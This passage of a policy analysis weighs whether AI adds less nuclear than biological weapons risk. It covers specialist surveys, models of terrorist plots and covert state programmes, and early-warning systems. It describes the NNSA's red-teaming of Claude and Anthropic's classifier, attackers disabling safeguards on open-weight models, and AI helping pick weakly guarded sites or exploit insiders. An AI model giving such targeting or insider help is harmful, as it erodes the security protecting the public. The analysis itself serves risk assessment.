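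Companies develop AI for biology because they can sell medicines, crops and laboratory services. Very few private customers have a use for a model of a nuclear explosion. Bajema and Zarka therefore expect that over the next decade, commercial AI will overlap much less with nuclear weapons work than with chemical or biological weapons work.

Allison and Herzog accept this reasoning for specialised tools, since nobody is likely to build a kind of nuclear model that no industry wants. But they argue that it fails for large language models, which companies train to be good at mathematics, programming and science in general because many customers use those skills. Such a model could acquire some ability in weapons physics even if its developer never intended it to.

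Both sides are probably right, because they have different tools in mind. Biology has public databases and programs such as AlphaFold that apply directly to the molecules a weapons scientist might study. Nuclear weapons work has no comparable public tools or data. A general model could still help with the ordinary engineering in a nuclear programme, such as writing software, planning production and finding faults in machinery. Manufacturers also need those skills, so AI companies have a strong incentive to improve them.

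Commercial progress in other technologies matters too. Allison and Herzog note that many simulation programs are already free or commercially available. Bajema and Zarka report that experts are particularly concerned about combinations of AI, robotics and 3D printing, which could make components easier to produce. None of these technologies is specific to the nuclear industry, so that industry's small size does little to slow their progress.

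The lack of commercial overlap is therefore a reason to rank nuclear risk below biological risk, but the gap may shrink. It is wider when the useful AI is a specialised scientific tool than when it is a general assistant. Bajema and Zarka's study predates the latest general models, and they expected AI's role to grow considerably if such models mastered the basic laws of physics.

### Established nuclear states have little left to gain

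Several of the nine nuclear-armed states have refined their weapons over decades. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states in weapon design, because their weapons are already optimised. They think it may help a country new to weapon design more, because AI could sort through large amounts of technical data or help its scientists understand another country's technology.

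Established nuclear states could still use AI to save money. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over ten years to operate, maintain and modernise its nuclear forces. AI could reduce some of those costs by predicting when equipment will fail or simulating how weapons age. But lower maintenance costs wouldn't make a state that can already destroy dozens of cities much more destructive.

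Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could help established states make breakthroughs that have so far been out of reach, including weapons that work without the fission stage every current design depends on. Such breakthroughs would let them build weapons that no state can build now. But they would take much more than a good computer model, since even Bajema and Zarka's more optimistic respondents thought AI would help only where it had good data.

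This premise therefore holds fairly well for weapon design, but it does not extend to governments' use of AI in early warning and command systems, where the quality of the AI could affect whether they fire the weapons they already have.

### No non-state group has built one

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both wanted nuclear weapons, and neither came close to getting them. Their failures support a low estimate of the total nuclear risk from terrorists, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because so few groups have seriously tried.

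Suppose these two were the only serious attempts and each had the same independent chance of success. Even if that chance had been 78 per cent, there would still have been a 5 per cent probability of both failing. Nobody believes the chance was anywhere near that high, but the grounds for thinking it was tiny come from knowledge about fissile material, not from the two failures.

No terrorist has killed thousands of people with either a nuclear or a biological weapon, so the record separates the two less than one might expect. But terrorists have produced and released biological material, as Aum did repeatedly, while probably no group has held enough fissile material for a bomb.

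Past failures also cannot show how much AI would have helped. Aum prospected for uranium without success, and better advice might at most have persuaded it to stop sooner. Al-Qaeda already had a sketch of a bomb. Both groups lacked something more important than a better explanation of weapons physics.

### What the nuclear specialists told Bajema and Zarka

Bajema and Zarka's survey is the most direct public source on what nuclear specialists think about these premises.

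| Task | What respondents expected from AI | Limits they described |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and computer modelling | Most agreed that predictive AI could help with design | It needs good data |
| Generating designs for parts or equipment | Modest help from generative AI | It is less useful for specialised or classified designs |
| Manufacturing with 3D printing and robots | Small gains, mainly for non-nuclear components and some weapon parts | Many doubted its value for highly specialised or sensitive parts |
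| Enrichment and reprocessing | Possible help with efficiency and troubleshooting | Data are scarce and the processes are complex |

Most respondents agreed that AI could help with nuclear weapons design, and they saw some value even in the production of material, where the case for a low ranking is supposed to be strongest. They mostly expected AI to make existing work more efficient. Bajema and Zarka conclude that it does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Their comparison with biology seems to be their own reading of the survey, interviews and workshop rather than something respondents voted on.

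The specialists may have underestimated AI. Bajema and Zarka warn that nuclear experts can become dangerously complacent because nuclear technology changes slowly while AI changes fast. Their report is dated September 2025, so respondents were judging models much weaker than those available now. The respondents know fissile material and weapons engineering well, and neither has changed much since then, but their judgement of what a language model can contribute to engineering is probably more out of date.

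### Mueller against Bunn and Wier

The debate over nuclear terrorism predates concern about chatbots. The political scientist John Mueller set out the sceptical case in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He divided a terrorist bomb plot into 20 steps, including getting the material, moving it undetected, recruiting trustworthy specialists, building the device and taking it to the target. A group with an even chance at each step would have about a one-in-a-million chance of completing all 20. If its chance at each step were one in three, its overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

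Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier were more worried. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction: How Difficult?* (2006), they accepted that building a bomb would be very hard for terrorists, but argued that a capable, well-organised group with enough fissile material might be able to make a crude one. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar judgement in 1977 about small groups without access to classified documents. In a separate 2006 paper, Bunn used illustrative figures that gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years.

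Mueller's figure depends heavily on how he divides the work into steps, which are not independent. Bunn and Wier rely on weapons experts' judgement about something no group has done. Still, both sides regard nuclear material as essential, and neither thinks an ordinary terrorist cell could build a bomb just by downloading instructions.

They differ more in what they imply about AI. If AI raised a group's chance at each of five of Mueller's 20 steps from 50 to 75 per cent, the group's overall chance would be more than seven times higher, but still only about one in 138,000. On his view, AI could cause a large relative increase in risk but a negligible absolute one, because most of the obstacles would remain.

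On Bunn and Wier's view, AI matters mainly after a group has obtained nuclear material. A highly capable group might succeed without AI, so AI could make more difference to a less capable group that obtained material through luck or an insider. If AI raised that group's chance of building a working bomb from 10 to 30 per cent, the danger would be much greater. But AI could have this effect only when such a group obtained the material, so guarding the material would still be the best protection.

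The arguments for a low ranking are hard to use together. If a group with fissile material can easily build a bomb, AI has little to add, but the total risk is higher than sceptics think. The harder it is to build a bomb even with the material, the lower the total risk, but the more AI could help. In either case, an analyst can still defend a low ranking by pointing to the scarcity of fissile material, which the other arguments cannot replace.

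### Which actors does the argument cover?

The argument is strongest for individuals and groups that have no fissile material and no realistic way to produce it. AI barely helps them get it, so better knowledge of weapons physics would almost never lead to a bomb. Among these actors, AI can reasonably be expected to add fewer successful nuclear attacks than biological, chemical or radiological ones. It is less certain that nuclear attacks would also add the fewest deaths, because a single one could kill so many people.

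The low ranking depends on the difficulty of getting fissile material, so it does not apply to a group that already has the material. AI could help such a group with the remaining work. These groups are probably very rare, if any exist, but the low ranking would offer little reassurance to a government that learned material was missing.

The argument for ranking nuclear risk lowest is much weaker for a state that wants its first weapon. Such a state can build plants, employ engineers and spend years solving problems, so fissile material is a long and expensive project for it rather than an almost impassable barrier. AI help with production, manufacturing and troubleshooting could shorten that project. It doesn't matter in this case that no terrorist has built a bomb or that established states already have good designs.

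Allison and Herzog think AI could also lead some states to pursue a bomb they had ruled out as too difficult. They discuss a more sceptical view from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes, just as weak institutions and missing practical skills slowed earlier programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who know how to use it.

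Montgomery's doubts fit Hymans's evidence that badly run programmes waste years even when the science is well known. An AI model could help a government's engineers work out why a machine keeps failing, but it couldn't make the government listen to them. Among governments seeking nuclear weapons, AI may therefore be most useful to a competent one that lacks a few specialists. The survey offers some support for this, since Bajema and Zarka expected new nuclear states to gain more than established ones.

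## What are the strongest objections to ranking nuclear risk lowest?

Two objections, both about states, overturn the low ranking. AI could help a government build its first nuclear weapon and hide the work, and it could make nuclear-armed governments more likely to use the weapons they already have. Other objections weaken the case for the low ranking but don't reverse it. AI might help attackers get into nuclear sites, researchers have published very few tests of AI models' nuclear capabilities, and a nuclear attack would be so destructive that even a small added risk deserves attention. For individuals and small groups, nuclear weapons probably still rank below biological ones.

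### Stealing material or sabotaging a site

Terrorists could try to steal fissile material instead of producing it, because guarded facilities already hold stocks of it. If AI helped them get past the guards, it would weaken the main barrier between them and a bomb.

VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum discussed this possibility with specialists in AI and nuclear security at workshops in 2025. Lackner and Kara published their conclusions that December, and the Frontier Model Forum published its own in January 2026. The Forum also paid for the workshops, so the two papers are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

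The specialists thought AI would help most with choosing a target and planning an attack. The civilian nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its sites. In the past, people often had to request this information and read through it themselves, and most attackers could not have understood so much technical detail. An AI model might be able to interpret it for them, and could lead them to a poorly protected site. Some of the specialists doubted that this was new, since older software can also search large amounts of data. Both papers predict that AI will speed up familiar kinds of attack more than it will create new ones.

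Nuclear sites also have several independent barriers, so an intruder who beats one still faces the others, and AI would probably help an attacker more against some than others. Operators protect the most dangerous material most strictly. Lackner and Kara expect that an attacker would probably still need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk sites.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief faces four independent barriers and has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each. The overall chance is one in 10,000, the same as the chance of obtaining fissile material in the earlier worked example. It rises fourfold if AI doubles the thief's chance at two barriers, and sixteenfold if AI doubles it at all four. In the worked example, the chance of obtaining fissile material has to rise about fourteenfold before AI adds as many expected deaths from terrorist nuclear attacks as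 from biological ones. Help with only part of a theft therefore leaves nuclear risk well below biological risk, but moderate help with every part could lift it above.

Real barriers are not fully independent. An employee with the right access might get past several of them, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks AI could help attackers identify and exploit potential insiders. Such help is probably the most plausible way for AI to greatly increase the risk of theft, because it would weaken several defences at once.

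The workshops took place before the latest gains in AI hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The same month, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating in cybersecurity. Such models could let a small group attempt the kind of computer break-in that RAND's scale lists only for larger teams, though neither finding shows that a model could break into a nuclear site.

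Better hacking would lower the digital barriers more than the physical ones. Facilities can disconnect their most important control systems from outside networks, which makes a remote attack much harder. Hackers might steal information about a site or interfere with its alarms, but somebody would still have to carry the nuclear material out. AI models that help hackers can also help operators find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

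Cyber gains may matter more for sabotage than for theft, because a saboteur does not have to remove anything. Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whose radiation effects are still significant almost 40 years later, as an example of what a successful attack on a power plant could cause. But sabotage would release radiation without giving anyone a nuclear weapon, so it counts against the low ranking only if "nuclear risk" includes attacks on facilities.

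AI companies cannot prevent such attacks alone. Lackner and Kara point out that malicious users can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models, so nuclear sites have to plan for attackers with capable AI. They expect the nuclear security community to carry most of the responsibility. Better site security would also protect against thieves who do not use AI.

This objection narrows the gap between nuclear and other risks most for organised groups with money, patience and perhaps an insider, and little for a lone novice, who would still have to get past armed guards.

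### Building a first weapon in secret

A state that wants its first nuclear weapon can produce its own fissile material, but the plants it needs are hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* argues that AI and new manufacturing methods could make a programme smaller and easier to hide. If governments believed that inspectors were falling behind, more of them might try to build a weapon in secret.

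Allison and Herzog explored this idea with a mathematical model. They gave one score, *P*, to a secret programme's ability to evade detection and another, *D*, to the world's ability to detect it. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

> RAI = *P* − *D*

The concealment score starts at 20 and the detection score at 50, so the index starts at −30 and detection is almost certain. Allison and Herzog expect commercial technology to improve smoothly and then level off, so *P* follows an S-shaped curve:

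> *P* = 120 ÷ (1 + 5*e*<sup>−*gt*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time in years, *g* is the growth rate and 120 is the ceiling. Detection improves in sudden steps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The index then determines the chance that inspectors catch a programme:

> Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>0.4 × RAI</sup>)

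However far concealment gets ahead, the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent.

Allison and Herzog also had to assume a rate of attempts for the model. They gave each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme, which makes one attempt every 20 years on average. They checked this rate against the secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, a count that leaves out any programme nobody has discovered.

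The study compared three growth rates. Concealment technology doubles every three years in the "Limited AI" scenario, as it did before the recent AI boom, every 25 months in "Disruptive AI", and every seven months in "Transformative AI". The study also tested each rate with a "moonshot" of three early, large improvements in detection. In some versions, states respond to a big concealment advantage by making up to four times as many attempts.

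The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, states respond | Moonshot, states respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The differences between the rows best show what faster AI adds. With ordinary detection, faster AI raises the chance by 7 to 17 percentage points if states do not respond, and by up to 60 points if they do. The largest increase therefore depends on how governments behave as well as on what AI can do.

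These numbers do not come from tests of AI models. Allison and Herzog call the index a way to structure analysis rather than a predictive tool, and some of the results follow almost directly from their assumptions. For example, concealment can reach 120, but detection never exceeds 82, even with the moonshot. Inspectors therefore cannot win in the model if AI progresses fast enough, so the model is poor evidence that investing in detection would fail in such a world.

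The paper's discussion of its assumptions also appears to contain an error. It says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its equations imply a fall of only about 6 per cent. This does not affect the figures in the table, but it weakens the paper's claim that raising this minimum is among the most effective ways to reduce risk.

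A badly managed nuclear programme could stay hidden for ten years and still fail to produce a bomb, as Hymans's history of slow nuclear programmes suggests.

AI can help inspectors too. Allison and Herzog describe software that searches satellite images for suspicious sites, and trade, financial and shipping records for illicit purchases. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring.

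Allison and Herzog worry that inspectors will adopt such tools too slowly. New methods need funding and testing, and governments may object to closer monitoring on their territory, whereas a company can make a general-purpose AI system better at engineering without anyone's permission. This is a reasonable argument for expecting concealment to improve faster than detection, but the model assumes this difference in speed and so cannot confirm it.

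Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, is more sceptical and thinks AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread. In a paper for a Federation of American Scientists roundtable, he argues that AI needs extensive data on how the weapons perform, which the oldest nuclear powers have and newcomers lack. His main exception is China, which already has nuclear weapons and could improve its designs quickly if it obtained more test data.

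Long's reply is strong on warhead design but does not cover production or concealment. A new nuclear state might use AI to keep its machines running, find suppliers or disguise purchases, none of which requires data from nuclear tests.

AI might reduce both the cost of a nuclear programme and the chance of getting caught, so there is no good basis for ranking nuclear risk lowest for a state seeking its first nuclear weapon. The evidence is not strong enough to rank it first for these states either, since Bajema and Zarka also expect well-resourced states to gain a lot from AI in biology.

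### Too little testing

Nuclear risk may look low only because few people have measured it. AI companies lack the classified knowledge needed to judge many of their models' answers about nuclear weapons. The best-documented attempt to solve this problem is a partnership between Anthropic and the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency.

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which meant its specialists tried to get dangerous information out of the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

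After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

The NNSA could not share all its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts to test the classifier, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

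These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 benign ones. Even with no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be almost 4 per cent.

Even a much lower rate would matter, because very few people who discuss nuclear topics want to build a bomb. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the benign ones. About 99 of every 100 flagged conversations would then be benign, and somebody would have to review them.

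Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. In August 2025, the classifier covered a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

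The classifier's accuracy measures how well Anthropic can spot a dangerous request, and would be the same whether Claude's answer was useless or invaluable to a weapons programme. Red-teaming would settle how useful the answers are, but Anthropic's account gives no results from it. The omission is hard to interpret, because the government might classify a reassuring result as well as an alarming one.

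The United States has since expanded its testing. CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating commercial AI, signed new agreements with developers that allow tests in classified environments. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. A government taskforce on AI and national security also includes the Energy Department, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The U.S. Department of Commerce lists radiological and nuclear security among the taskforce's subjects.

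This kind of testing depends on good relations between companies and the government. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on military use. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The dispute put at risk the partnership that had produced the most public information about testing AI models for nuclear risk.

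For terrorists, the lack of tests matters less than it seems, because a small group would still have no fissile material even if a secret test showed that a model understood weapons physics perfectly. The Frontier Model Forum adds that it is difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that is dangerous on its own, other than information about getting past a site's security.

The gap is more serious for states, because Amazon's experiment covered only non-experts. A nuclear programme also involves ordinary industrial work, so researchers could test some of AI's value to a government's engineers without using secret information. They could give experienced engineers an unfamiliar but harmless production problem and measure whether AI helps them solve it faster.

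The lack of testing is a reason to be less confident in the low ranking, especially for states, but not to reverse it, because tests that nobody has run or published could either support or contradict it.

### AI in early warning and command

AI could change the chance that a government uses the nuclear weapons it already has. The Federation of American Scientists discussed this danger at a roundtable in February 2026 with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. It organised the event with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

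The participants identified eight areas where governments might use AI in nuclear work, including weapons research, maintenance, early warning, planning and advice to leaders. They thought the risk varied widely across these areas. A mistaken maintenance forecast might leave a missile out of service, but bad advice in a crisis could contribute to a nuclear war.

Speed is one of the main concerns in the roundtable report. Diplomats and officials take time to talk to one another, and during a crisis this delay gives leaders a chance to discover a mistake or back down. AI could process information faster and leave less time for doubt. The report also warns that AI could help one country find another's hidden weapons. A government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might then fire them first.

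Long thinks some of these fears are exaggerated. American early warning systems already use highly automated processing of infrared and radar data, so he expects AI to add only modestly to the risk of a false alarm. AI could also improve warnings by comparing a suspected attack with earlier missile launches and with intelligence about an enemy's readiness. He is more cautious about systems that recommend a course of action to the president, because researchers know little about how such advice would affect human judgement.

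AI could reduce false alarms but still raise the risk of a nuclear launch if it also speeds up decisions. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a country has ten serious false alarms a decade and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a launch, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a decade. If AI halved the number of false alarms, but having less time to check each one tripled its chance of leading to a launch, the risk would rise to about 0.15 per cent. A test of the warning system alone would show an improvement because it wouldn't measure the effect of faster decisions.

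The United States and China have rejected letting AI decide by itself to launch nuclear weapons, but Long warns that other governments might find the idea attractive. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once switched on, it would enable a launch under certain conditions without further action by Soviet leaders. Long attributes this choice to an unclear line of succession and to distrust between civilian leaders and the military. A modern leader with the same problems might prefer an AI system to a human deputy.

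AI companies are already arguing about such uses. Salem cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack. This use is defensive, but it would still require a decision under extreme time pressure.

AI in command systems could make nuclear war more likely even if AI made it no easier to acquire a weapon. Uplift tests measure help with acquisition, so they don't capture this danger. Export controls and chatbot safeguards would do little to prevent it. Useful measures would include realistic tests of officers and software together, and firm limits on what the software may decide.

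This objection rules out a low ranking for all the ways AI could increase nuclear danger, but not for the acquisition of weapons alone. Nuclear-armed states already have thousands of weapons and are bringing AI into the systems that control them. For these states, nuclear risk may well rank highest. This is a judgement based on the stakes, since nobody has measured whether AI makes a launch more or less likely.

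### Severity

A nuclear explosion could kill so many people that governments might want to act on even a tiny added risk. This is a sensible reason to pay attention to nuclear risk, but not necessarily to rank it higher. Expected deaths already account for how many people an attack would kill, so an analyst who ranks weapons by expected deaths and then moves nuclear up the list for its severity counts severity twice.

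The argument is stronger if the usual death toll estimates leave out some of the harm. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists includes escalation, systemic disruption and long-term damage to institutions among the consequences of an attack. If terrorists destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon, the national government might retaliate against a country it blamed, and the resulting war could kill far more people than the bomb.

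In the worked example, each successful terrorist nuclear attack kills 100,000 people. Each attack would have to kill about 2.7 million for AI to add as many expected deaths as in the biological case. If each attack had a 3 per cent chance of triggering a war that killed 90 million people, that would make up the difference. The ranking for terrorists is therefore sensitive to the chance of escalation, which is at least as hard to estimate as the chance of obtaining fissile material.

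However, biological attacks could also be far worse than the worked example assumes. A transmissible pathogen might kill millions of people in many countries, and governments might retaliate for a biological attack too. Counting the worst cases for nuclear weapons but not for biological ones would bias the comparison. Severity is a much better reason to rank nuclear weapons above chemical and radiological weapons than above biological ones.

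Severity also affects how long governments can safely wait for evidence. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. Companies can improve their defences against cybercrime by learning from many small attacks, but no government can responsibly wait for a few nuclear attacks to find out whether AI has made them more likely.

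The attention nuclear risk deserves also depends on what that attention would achieve. Guarding fissile material reduces the danger from terrorists whether or not they use AI, so the severity of a nuclear attack is a very good reason for governments to pay for it. Severity is a weaker reason for an AI company to move staff from biological to nuclear safeguards, because a chatbot's refusal does much less to stop a group that already lacks fissile material.
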